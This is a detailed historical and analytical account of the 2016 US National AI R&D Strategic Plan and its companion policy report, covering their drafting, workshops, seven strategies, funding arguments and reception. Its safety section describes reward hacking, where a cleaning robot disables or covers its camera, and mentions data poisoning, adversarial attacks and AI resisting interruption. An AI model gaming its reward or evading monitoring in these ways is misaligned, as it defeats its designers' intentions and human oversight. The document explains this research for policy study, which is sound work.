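# The First US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan (October 2016)

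## How the plan was made, May to October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was the first national strategy for AI research funded by the United States government, both in its own laboratories and in outside institutions such as universities. The plan sets seven priorities, one of which is the safety and security of AI systems, and ends with two recommendations for following them up. It lets each agency set its own research agenda. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, the officials who signed its covering letter, wrote that agencies would keep to their own missions and budgets but coordinate so that the overall portfolio fitted the plan. A companion policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out at the same time and covers regulation, jobs, fairness and weapons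 as well as research.

AI was booming when the plan was written. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had helped cut the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with 5 percent for humans. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The heads of Google and IBM were telling the press that they were rebuilding their companies around machine learning.

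### The bodies involved

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. Its director in 2016, John Holdren, also managed the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the executive branch coordinates science policy across agencies. Two subcommittees of the council's Committee on Technology produced the documents of October 2016.

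The older of the two bodies ran the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which has coordinated federal computing research since a 1991 act of Congress. By its own count, NITRD had 21 member agencies in 2016. Several of its working groups touched on AI, but none was responsible for coordinating AI research across agencies. The White House set up the newer body, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, in May 2016. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff.

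### From the May announcement to the June order

Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, began the public part of the work on 3 May 2016 with a blog post, which Robohub reprinted as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Felten wrote that AI was still confined to narrow tasks, but that people were increasingly relying on it to advise decisions and run machinery, and that it could "behave in surprising ways". He announced four public workshops, a public report later in the year that would draw on them, and the new subcommittee, which would first meet the following week. The subcommittee would watch for technical milestones and help agencies use AI in public services. Felten did not mention a research plan.

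Biegel and Kurose traced the plan to the White House actions of 3 May. Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-chaired the new subcommittee with Felten. According to Garris's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the subcommittee's charter dates from 6 May and lists seven functions, including publishing a strategic plan for unclassified AI research in consultation with NITRD. The administration had therefore committed to a plan before the first workshop met.

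On 15 June the subcommittee asked NITRD to draft the plan. It instructed that the plan should set clear research priorities, steer federal money towards areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the supply of AI researchers. The second instruction did much to shape how the drafters chose priorities, because it made companies' likely investment a test of what the government should fund. The third corresponds to the plan's seventh priority, on the research workforce.

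### The task force and its material

NITRD formed a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence with two co-chairs. Lynne Parker headed the division of the National Science Foundation (NSF) that funds research on intelligent systems; Federal News Network later credited her with leading the work on the plan. Jason Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other members came from:

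- the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the Department of Energy and NIST;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Agency;
- the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Justice;
- OSTP itself.

Counting IARPA, defence and intelligence bodies held four of the twelve places on the task force. Garris, who co-chaired the subcommittee that ordered the plan, also helped to produce it as a member of the task force. His slides list 16 agencies that gave input or approval, including some outside the task force, such as the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FBI. The plan also credits 17 other people, five of them from the NSF, with helping to write, edit and review it, but does not list who worked on which chapter.

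The task force drafted the plan from June to September, and the whole job took about four months from order to publication. Its sources included contributions from agencies, discussions at public meetings on AI, published research and the comments that OSTP collected from the public. The task force also used the results of a data call by the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. This formal request for information went to every agency that invested in research related to information technology. No NITRD group was coordinating AI research yet, so the data call was a practical way to find out what the government was already doing.

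### The workshops

Meanwhile, OSTP co-hosted each of its public meetings with a university or professional body. The National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, also co-hosted the meetings in Seattle and New York.

| Date (2016) | Place | OSTP's partner | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
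| 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | New York University | Social and economic impacts |

Felten had announced four workshops, and the plan still refers to four, but the companion report counts five. The additional one is the Palo Alto session, held within the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. At first people counted it separately. Ehlinger, in *White House seeks public input on artificial intelligence*, reported in late June that OSTP had hosted two workshops "and another event last week". A day later the Computing Community Consortium, in *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), called Pittsburgh the third workshop and New York the fourth and last. By September OSTP was referring to five events,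 and the companion report lists all five as workshops. It gives total in-person attendance as more than 2,000, with over 3,500 more people watching the livestream from Washington alone.

Speakers raised safety well before the meeting devoted to it. Felten told the Seattle audience that keeping AI "safe, controllable and predictable" as it grew more complex was already a problem. Conn (2016) covered the first two meetings in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Conn reported that in Seattle, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI argued that there was ample time to deal with AI as capable as people, and that jobs and privacy should come first. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that increasingly complex software would behave in unexpected ways. Bryant Walker Smith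 asked who would decide when a system was safe enough for the general public. Pedro Domingos said that learning systems often fail differently from people, which makes their failures harder to foresee.

The Washington meeting was more optimistic. Milind Tambe described adapting game-theory software for protecting airports and ports to combat poaching. Stephen Smith presented traffic lights that anticipate traffic, and admitted that an early version had left out pedestrians. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explained that birdwatching records are skewed because volunteers go where they expect birds, and that police records have the same problem because officers patrol where they expect criminals. Several of these projects also appear in the companion report as examples of AI for the public good.

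The organisers gave the New York workshop a horizon of five to ten years and five subjects: social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke at New York University that day, and the plan cites his speech at the start of its assumptions about the future of AI. The plan also cites talks from the Washington workshop as sources on the benefits of AI in medicine, education and public welfare. It is hard to say how much the workshops shaped the plan beyond such citations, because their official outlet was the companion report.

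### The safety workshop at Carnegie Mellon

The Pittsburgh meeting was the closest to the plan's safety priority. Its organisers held it partly to help get AI into use. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they wrote that many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on exploiting AI, and that some experts ranked assurance above better algorithms. Their example was a driverless car going through roadworks on a rainy night. The problem is harder, they added, when a system changes its own behaviour by learning, and harder still when it has to deal with separately built systems that are also learning. In Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016), William Scherlis, the computer scientist who organised the event, said there was a "window of opportunity"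 to build safety into engineering practice while the practice was still forming.

Carnegie Mellon invited white papers for a technical day on 27 June, which it hosted to prepare for the public one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) records the programme. Scherlis and Felten opened, followed by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which lists a talk from that day titled *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. In the second session, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke between two Carnegie Mellon computer scientists, Andrew Moore and Tom Mitchell. Mallah was the only speaker on either day from an organisation devoted to extreme risks. In the third session, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain, spoke alongside Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon and Robert Rahmer of IARPA. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei and several colleagues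 on accidents in machine-learning systems, had come out the week before.

The public workshop on 28 June opened with a welcome from Felten and Scherlis, followed by 17 speakers in four sessions. The first session covered applications and safety requirements, and most of its speakers came from government: Matheny of IARPA, John Launchbury of DARPA and Andy Grotto of the National Security Council, joined by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. In the second, four university researchers, Dietterich, Claire Tomlin, Emma Brunskill and Michael Littman, discussed algorithms, explanations and "intrinsic safety", meaning safety built into the algorithm itself. Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon and Sarah Loos of Google spoke in the third, on mathematical models and reasoning. The last session was on systems engineering, and the car industry was well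 represented, with speakers including Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the parts maker ZF. Judging by the session titles, the workshop was mostly about making the systems of the time reliable.

Matheny and Launchbury are the clearest link between the Pittsburgh meeting and the plan. Matheny co-chaired the task force and Launchbury was a member. NITRD had been ordered to write the plan only 13 days before the meeting. People who heard two days of argument about assurance could easily have used some of it when drafting, but the fact that some people took part in both cannot show that any particular passage came from the meeting.

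### Public comments and release

The day before the public workshop, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a public call for written comments with no binding effect. One of its stated purposes was to recommend directions for research. The first four of its eleven topics repeated themes from the workshops, including safety and control. Two more, the most pressing fundamental questions in AI and the most important gaps in existing research, were central to a research plan. The rest covered scientific training, research across disciplines, useful datasets, incentive prizes and anything else a respondent thought OSTP should consider. People had less than four weeks to respond, until 22 July, and OSTP would not consider answers longer than 2,000 words.

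It received 161 responses, from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. On 6 September, Felten and his colleague Terah Lyons announced that OSTP was releasing the comments in full, as a readable document and as a data file for software (Felten and Lyons 2016). The task force was still drafting the plan when the comment deadline passed, so it could use the comments, and the plan lists them among its sources. In the same post, Felten and Lyons announced an AI event at the White House Frontiers Conference, which the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon were to co-host in Pittsburgh in October.

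The administration timed both documents for that conference, and their dates differ slightly as a result. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, dated their letter at the front of the companion report 12 October. Biegel and Kurose dated their letter at the front of the plan 13 October, the day President Obama was to speak in Pittsburgh. The earlier date is the better one for the release, because NITRD's newsletter gives it for the plan and the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported both documents as published before Obama spoke.

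The Computing Research Association noted in *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016) that the plan had received less press than its companion report, and reprinted all seven of the plan's priorities.

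## The seven strategies and the case for federal money

The National Science and Technology Council's plan rests on the assumption that companies would keep increasing their spending on AI but neglect some important research. The task force thought spending would grow because recent successes had raised expected returns. It thought companies would neglect some research because the results are public goods, which anyone can use whether or not they helped pay for them.

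In the National Science and Technology Council's companion report, the subcommittee argued that firms do less basic research than would be good for the country because they compare only their own costs with their own returns. Basic research takes a long time to pay off, and the firm that does it bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefits. This reasoning supported the subcommittee's June instruction to fund what industry would not. The task force took that to mean long-term, high-risk research and fields without a consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and national security.

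In 2015 the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies, and the subcommittee's preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. By comparison, the National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion. Neither document explains how agencies decided which projects counted as AI-related, so the totals are rough.

### How strong the evidence was

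The subcommittee also wrote that research spending was between a half and a quarter of the level that would be best for economic growth. The claim appears in a passage about AI, but it concerns research of every kind. Of the three works cited for it, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) is the closest match. It conservatively estimated that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. The inverse is a half to a quarter, but the subcommittee left out "at least", which makes its claim, if anything, more modest than the paper's.

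*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) compared what American firms gained from their own research with what society as a whole gained from it. It used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate cause and effect, and found that society gained at least twice as much as the firms did. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) later extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private gains had risen from three to four, so the gap was probably not closing when the task force wrote. The third work is a survey of the literature.

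None of these findings is specific to AI, a field in which companies were already investing heavily and publishing much of what they found. The findings also don't establish how a government should close the gap between social and private returns, since it could give companies tax credits instead of funding research grants. The subcommittee's case for AI in particular was weaker. The president's economic advisers had calculated that doubling or tripling research spending in all fields would benefit the country. The subcommittee accepted that the budget might not allow this, and proposed larger increases in a few fields of high economic and strategic value. It included AI partly because research agencies reported that AI researchers could put much more money to good use.

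The task force relied more on history. It traced the foundations of the World Wide Web and deep learning to the 1960s, some 30 years before either began to transform technology. Its most detailed example is Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. DARPA paid for research on software assistants that learn from experience, and encouraged the researchers to commercialise it. They founded a company in 2007, which Apple bought in 2010. These cases show that long-term public funding can lead to successful technology, but not how often it does, because the task force chose successful ones.

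The argument has a larger gap. The task force wrote that its priorities were areas industry was unlikely to address, but gave no figures for what companies were spending on each kind of research. The claim is not obviously true for some of its topics, such as speech recognition and specialised chips.

### Long-term research

According to a note in the plan, the order of the seven strategies is not a ranking. The accompanying diagram shows basic research in Strategies 1 and 2, with the other five strategies as foundations beneath them. But the task force called long-term research, the subject of Strategy 1, one of the most important federal priorities, and it divided Strategy 1 into nine topics, more than any other strategy.

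Several of the nine research areas concern what machine learning could not yet do well. Researchers needed better ways to clean unreliable data, handle rare events and learn when data are scarce. The task force suggested combining data with existing knowledge, such as the law of gravity. It also wanted theoretical research, because machine learning often worked well in practice but nobody had a unified account of why, or of which problems it could never solve.

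General-purpose AI is a separate research topic in the plan. The goal was a system with the flexibility of human intelligence that could apply what it learned in one field to another. AlphaGo could play only Go, and adapting it for wider use would have taken significant re-engineering. A related topic, human-like AI, covers learning from a few examples or from instruction. A Go master might have trained on a few thousand games, while AlphaGo played so many that a person would need hundreds of years to play the same number.

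Other topics were closer to engineering. A central planner can direct a team of AI systems, but if the planner fails, so does the whole team. Spreading the planning across the team avoids this but requires algorithms that are harder to design and often less efficient. Robots needed to cope with rough ground and unfamiliar objects. Two topics covered hardware. The task force expected that chips designed for AI would make it faster, and that AI could help supercomputers save energy and recover from faults.

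### Collaboration and the cancer example

Strategy 2 assumes that most AI systems will work with people instead of replacing them. Existing methods of collaboration were "point solutions", each built for one setting, and the task force wanted general ones. It described three ways to divide the work. The machine can support a person with side tasks such as retrieving information, take over when the person is overloaded, or do tasks that people do badly, such as reacting very fast in a nuclear control room.

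Each arrangement can fail if people trust the machine too much or too little. The research problems therefore include interfaces that keep operators informed and software that can judge when an interruption is worthwhile. Language was another weak point, since systems could follow fluent English in a quiet room but not children's speech, heavy accents or speech over background noise.

The best evidence in the two documents for collaboration between people and AI comes from cancer pathology. *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) described a system that won a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The system cut each scanned slide into small patches, estimated the chance of a tumour in each one, and combined the estimates into a score for the slide. The organisers also had a pathologist read the 130 test slides,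 and Wang and colleagues combined the pathologist's judgements with the system's.

| Reader | AUC | 1 − AUC | "Error rate" in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.925 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Pathologist alone | 0.9664 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The percentages are based on the area under the curve (AUC), not on the share of slides each reader got wrong. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen slide with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. The AI therefore ranked about 7.5 percent of such pairs wrongly. Before rounding, the pathologist's figure fell from 3.36 to 0.52 percent with the AI's help, which is the reduction in error of about 85 percent that both documents report.

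The result supported the case for collaboration because adding the machine's judgements to the pathologist's removed most of the remaining error, even though the machine's own error rate was more than twice the pathologist's. Wang and colleagues explained that the two tended to make different mistakes. The task force used the example, which came from research funded by the National Institutes of Health, to illustrate the value of fundamental research. In the companion report, it illustrates human-machine teams.

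It was a small test with a single pathologist. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists a score of 0.994 on the same test set for a system from Harvard and MIT working alone, almost as good as the 2016 combination of person and machine. The contest therefore no longer gives much reason to think that a pathologist improves on the best software. Hospitals are a harder setting. The review *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* lists uneven results across medical centres and dependence on carefully prepared datasets among the obstacles to clinical use.

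### Fairness and machine ethics

Strategy 3 is about how AI can follow the norms that people expect of each other, starting with fairness by design. The task force wanted people to be able to inspect systems' decisions for bias, so that software would not learn past discrimination and repeat it. The task force left open how far engineers could build fairness in.

An example in the companion report, borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, shows why good intentions are not enough. Suppose a company trains software to spot false names, and it finds that first names occurring only once in the data are more often invented. The rule works well for the population as a whole. But a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that occur only once, so the software will wrongly reject its members more often. This can happen even when the data represent the population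 perfectly.

The task force then turned to systems that must make ethical choices themselves. Ethical principles are vague, cultures disagree about them, and programmers need precision. One proposal was to train systems on difficult cases that people had already labelled with a judgement. The task force also described three rival designs:

- In a two-tier design, which Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed, one program does the work and a separate monitor judges whether its actions are legal and ethical.
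- Roman Yampolskiy argued that machine ethics was the wrong approach. Designers should use safety engineering to make sure that a system cannot harm people.
- Ronald Arkin's design, developed for military robots, places logical constraints on the system so that it can take only actions that ethical doctrine permits.

The plan does not choose among the three approaches. Each leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because a monitor has to recognise a violation, a safety engineer has to define harm, and a constraint has to be precise. The task force expected more general systems to need several layers of judgement, from quick rules to slower reasoning that could justify a decision.

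### Shared foundations and the workforce

Strategy 4, on safety and security, is the most closely related to the debate about advanced AI. The remaining strategies cover needs shared by researchers in every branch of AI.

Strategy 5 applies the public-goods argument to data. If only a few organisations hold good training data, everyone else's research suffers. The task force wanted agencies to share more of their own datasets, with records of where the data came from so that others could reproduce results. Sharing data conflicts with privacy, since removing names from a dataset does not always make the people in it anonymous, so the task force asked for research on safer ways to share. It also asked for public contributions to open-source software.

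Strategy 6 covered standards and benchmarks, for which NIST had two successful precedents. Its Text Retrieval Conference has given researchers a common test of search methods since 1992, and more than 250 groups have taken part. A series of face-recognition tests began in 1993. The task force wanted similar tests in other areas, with measures of explainability and unintended bias as well as accuracy. It suggested that agencies could let outside researchers use secure test environments to work on sensitive data that could not be released. It also suggested writing AI standards into government purchasing, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt them.

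Strategy 7 is the least developed. Press and industry reports described a shortage of AI experts, but no official data on the workforce existed. The task force asked for studies of supply, demand and diversity, after which the government could decide what to do, but did not propose a training programme.

### The plan's recommendations and limits

The plan ends with two recommendations. The first is that agencies should work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out Strategies 1 to 6. NITRD should consider forming a working group on AI, and agencies might need new funding programmes. The second is that NITRD should study how to create and sustain a healthy AI research workforce.

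Both recommendations are about organising further work, which reflects the limits the task force set itself. It left research agendas and budgets to the agencies, and the question of AI's effect on jobs to the president's economic advisers. It also set no policy on how anyone should research or use AI.

### The companion report's recommendations

The companion report covered policy. GeekWire reported that it made 24 recommendations, but the numbered list ends at 23. Most people who answered the public call for comments opposed broad rules for AI, and the subcommittee agreed that officials should start from existing law, adapting it where it didn't cover a risk. They should also weigh the dangers that AI removes as well as those it adds. The subcommittee's model was the new rule for small drones, which allowed flights only in daylight, below 400 feet and within the operator's sight, with limits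 to be loosened as evidence of safety accumulated. It said regulators would need senior technical experts to do this well. It also called for more open government data, steady growth in basic research and a study of how to enlarge and diversify the AI workforce, at a time when women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates. It said agencies that used AI in important decisions about individuals should have evidence that it was effective and fair. Other recommendations covered ethics teaching, international cooperation, cybersecurity and a single government policy on autonomous weapons.

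### Reception in 2016

Computing researchers welcomed the documents without examining them closely. The Computing Research Association reprinted the plan's priorities without criticism. The *AI RFI Response* (2018), from leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called the plan "a significant document" for setting government priorities.

Advocacy groups highlighted the parts closest to their own work. EPIC quoted the companion report's call for AI that is governable, open and transparent, and mentioned its lawsuits over drones and driverless cars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, noted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) that the companion report cited a MIRI paper.

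The press was more critical. Dave Gershgorn of Quartz wrote in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that the administration had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was relying more on economic forces than on set initiatives. GeekWire made the same complaint about job losses, for which the subcommittee had recommended only a follow-up report. Kelsey Atherton was kinder in Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the reports had at least started to raise questions. But he noted that a worker who matches faces by eye would need years of retraining to build the software that replaces them.

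It is only partly fair to criticize the plan for deferring questions. A research plan cannot decide who is liable when a driverless car causes harm or how to support people who lose their jobs, and only Congress could provide new money. Some of the questions were also scientifically unresolved. Nobody in 2016 knew how to reliably explain a deep neural network's outputs, so paying for research was a reasonable response.

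The task force could have ranked its priorities for funding, set milestones or suggested how to divide the $1.1 billion, but it covered most of the field and left the detailed roadmaps to others. An agency could have justified almost any AI project under one of the seven strategies, so the plan was easy to agree to and agencies could hardly fail to follow it.

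## What the 2016 documents said about safety and general AI

Strategy 4 of the National Science and Technology Council's plan begins by stating that before an AI system comes into widespread use, people need assurance that it will operate safely, securely and under control. Nearly all of the strategy's roughly three pages are about systems that existed in 2016 or soon would, but the last paragraph is about software that rewrites itself.

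The task force gave four reasons why this assurance is hard to get. An AI system often works in an environment with more possible states than anyone can test, so it may meet conditions its designers never considered. A system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways its designers can't predict, because its behaviour depends on what it learns without supervision. The task force called this emergent behaviour. Human goals are also hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goal programmed into a system may differ from the one its designers intended, a problem called goal misspecification. Finally, the performance of many systems depends on the people who use them, so a system's safety may vary from one operator to another.

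### The five research areas

The strategy then sets out five areas of research, beginning with explainability. Deep learning gave users few ways to find out why a system produced a particular result. This was a serious drawback in medicine, where a doctor has to justify a diagnosis. Decision trees, an older technique that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, are easy to interpret but generally less accurate. The task force wanted systems that could explain their results, but did not say how researchers might build them without losing accuracy.

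To explain what would make AI trustworthy, the task force pointed to complex machinery that people already rely on, such as a vehicle's manual controls. Drivers can see how the controls operate, accept what they do, evaluate them, count on them to respond as intended, and recover control when they want it. AI designers would have to build systems with similar qualities, and operators would have to take the time to learn a system's limits.

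Verification checks that a system meets its formal specification, and validation checks that it meets its user's needs. The difference matters for goal misspecification because a system built to the wrong specification can still pass verification. The task force also thought that systems running alone for long periods might need to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. Its example was NASA software from 2003 that spots anomalies in spacecraft data. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. This result is encouraging for mechanical and electrical faults but less so for misspecified goals, since a system that has pursued the wrong goal from the start would show no anomaly.

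Security research had to cover attacks specific to AI as well as ordinary hacking. An attacker can contaminate a system's training data, modify the algorithm, or subtly change an object so that the system misidentifies it. The task force gave the example of prosthetics that fool face recognition.

The fifth area, long-term safety and value alignment, takes up two sentences. According to the first, AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which the software makes substantial changes to itself. To keep such systems safe, the second calls for research on self-monitoring, confinement during evaluation, value learning, and values that provably survive self-modification.

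The task force wanted the monitors to compare a system's behaviour with the original goals of its human designers. Each monitor would therefore need its own description of those goals, which raises the same problem of translating human goals into instructions. Value learning might avoid this problem, because the system infers what its users want instead of relying on a programmer to write it down. But a system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the values it has learned, which is why the task force asked for proofs.

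These two sentences put the problem on a list of subjects that agencies could fund, and they came with a reading list. A footnote to Strategy 4 names four works:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues;
- *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark;
- an article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on rising concerns about AI;
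- a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI, which Roman Yampolskiy co-wrote.

### The cleaning robot

The National Science and Technology Council's companion report made more use of *Concrete Problems*, which several workshop speakers had mentioned. It reproduced the paper's overview of five safety problems, all illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from June 2016, uses a cleaning robot to illustrate safety problems. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. It might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, or use cleaning methods on a factory floor that are safe only in an office. It has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper without constantly asking people what belongs to them. It might also find a way to earn its reward without doing the job properly,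 which researchers call reward hacking.

Reward hacking starts with a reasonable decision to give a robot a number to maximise. Suppose a designer who wants a clean office gives the robot one point for every minute in which its camera detects no mess, and cleaning takes 40 minutes. Over an hour, a robot that cleans the office earns 20 points, while one that disables its camera at the start earns 60. If the designer protects the camera, the robot can still cover the mess with something opaque or hide from people who might show it new messes.

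Amodei and colleagues class reward hacking, a concrete case of goal misspecification, among the problems that would remain even with perfect learning and infinite data, because the fault is in the objective. Side effects such as the broken vase belong to the same class, and the obvious remedies fail there too. Penalising the robot for breaking vases would not protect the many other things in an office that it could damage. If the designer penalised every change to the room, the robot would try to stop other people from changing it.

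The subcommittee summed up the five problems as a question of how to give machines common sense. That fits the wet mop example but describes reward hacking poorly. A robot that covers up a mess may understand the room very well, but it has no reason to do what its designer meant.

### Testing and safety engineering

Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the university's workshop that extensive testing was the best protection available while algorithms remained opaque. He said engineers should make a long list of bad outcomes and create specialised tests for them. The subcommittee cited a notorious case in which photo-captioning software labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. Its developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos, but tests that concentrated on human faces could have revealed the problem.

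Moore's method works only if somebody thinks of the bad outcome in advance. The Future of Life Institute raised this difficulty in a comment to OSTP that MIRI excerpted, writing that people take many of their own values for granted, so they leave some out however hard they try to list them.

The companion report's longer-term remedy was to turn AI into a mature branch of engineering. Engineering fields tend to begin as a craft, pass through a commercial stage of skilled practice and rules of thumb, and end up with established theory and educated professionals. Machine learning in 2016 still depended heavily on intuition and experiment. The builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants already knew how to manage risk and make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Recommendation 19, which assigned nothing to a federal agency, was that AI professionals, safety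 professionals and their societies should work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

### The argument that policy need not depend on superintelligence

The companion report defines general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It describes a "broad chasm" between such a system and the narrow AI of 2016. The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The report also describes how a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, and so on, until people lost control of their future or died out. A footnote adds that such an intelligence explosion was far from certain, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

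The committee concluded that these fears should have "little impact on current policy" because, in its view, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those things were dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

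This argument was useful in 2016 because people who disagreed about superintelligence could agree on a research budget. The argument depends on near-term safety work carrying over to much stronger systems. Amodei and colleagues gave some support for that assumption, since they expected the same fundamental problems to become more important as AI advanced. They also thought it more productive to study accidents in practical systems than to discuss extreme scenarios. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further and wrote in its comment to OSTP that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

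But *Concrete Problems* also says that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. A weak system could therefore pass every test only because it lacked that ability. Andrew Critch of MIRI made a related objection in his comment, writing that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should approach superintelligent machines like that. He wanted a theory that people could use to reason about such a machine before they ran it, even in testing. Research on oversight or value learning might well apply to more advanced systems, but good test results from weaker systems are much less reassuring.

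The argument also assumes that researchers would have decades to discover what had failed to carry over and fix it. President Obama made the same assumption in an interview with *Wired*, parts of which MIRI reprinted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show it coming over three or five decades, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could work out what to do. With only a few years' warning, a government that takes fears about general AI seriously may want to slow its development.

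The argument partly assumes its conclusion. The policies look the same in both cases because the committee's list already includes research on how to manage longer-term capabilities. That research is the main thing a worried government would have wanted in 2016, and it would be harder to justify if superintelligence were impossible.

Strategy 4 shows that the administration took long-term AI safety seriously enough to specify the research it required. That research concerned values that could provably survive self-modification, which no narrow system of the time needed. The companion report told policymakers that they could mostly set superintelligence aside. The plan is compatible with that advice but leaves a different impression, because it told research agencies what to study in case superintelligence could not be set aside.

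### The disagreement in the public comments

MIRI published excerpts from 14 of the 161 responses to OSTP's request for information, choosing ones about safety and the long-term future. The excerpts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics that it considered ready to start: how to keep a system behaving as intended when human feedback becomes rare, how to stop it from resisting interruption, how to deal with reward hacking, and how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers tackle value alignment before serious problems occurred. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted more theoretical work, which he thought could produce much stronger guarantees about advanced systems than many people believed possible.

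On the other side, Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". He thought fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. Soares had explicitly rejected that idea. He worried that a system programmed with the wrong goal might pursue it all too well, which requires no consciousness. The companion report also contradicts Day, though in a passage about bias, where the subcommittee called it a common misconception that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose.

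Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, made a better objection. He wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, or even shown that it was a real possibility, so officials should not speak as if it were known. He also thought that companies and private research groups were already ahead of the government on these questions. His point about evidence was fair in 2016 and a good reason to avoid alarming language, but research was still needed to find out whether the risk was real.

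In AAAI's comment, Stephen Smith reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and warned against curtailing research because of false perceptions of threat. Yet he called safety research urgent and asked for funding to create a discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Soares was far more worried about advanced AI but recommended against broad regulation, so fear of superintelligence did not reliably predict support for government intervention in these comments.

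MIRI called the companion report "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI reasonable, even though the committee had said that superintelligence should not drive policy. This is partly because the administration's documents contained roughly what Soares had asked for.

### Milestones and the 2016 forecast

The subcommittee allowed for the possibility that general AI was not decades away. Under Recommendation 10, it would monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. Recommendation 11 extended the monitoring to other countries, and Recommendation 12 called for companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to arrive soon. The subcommittee foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and harder to monitor.

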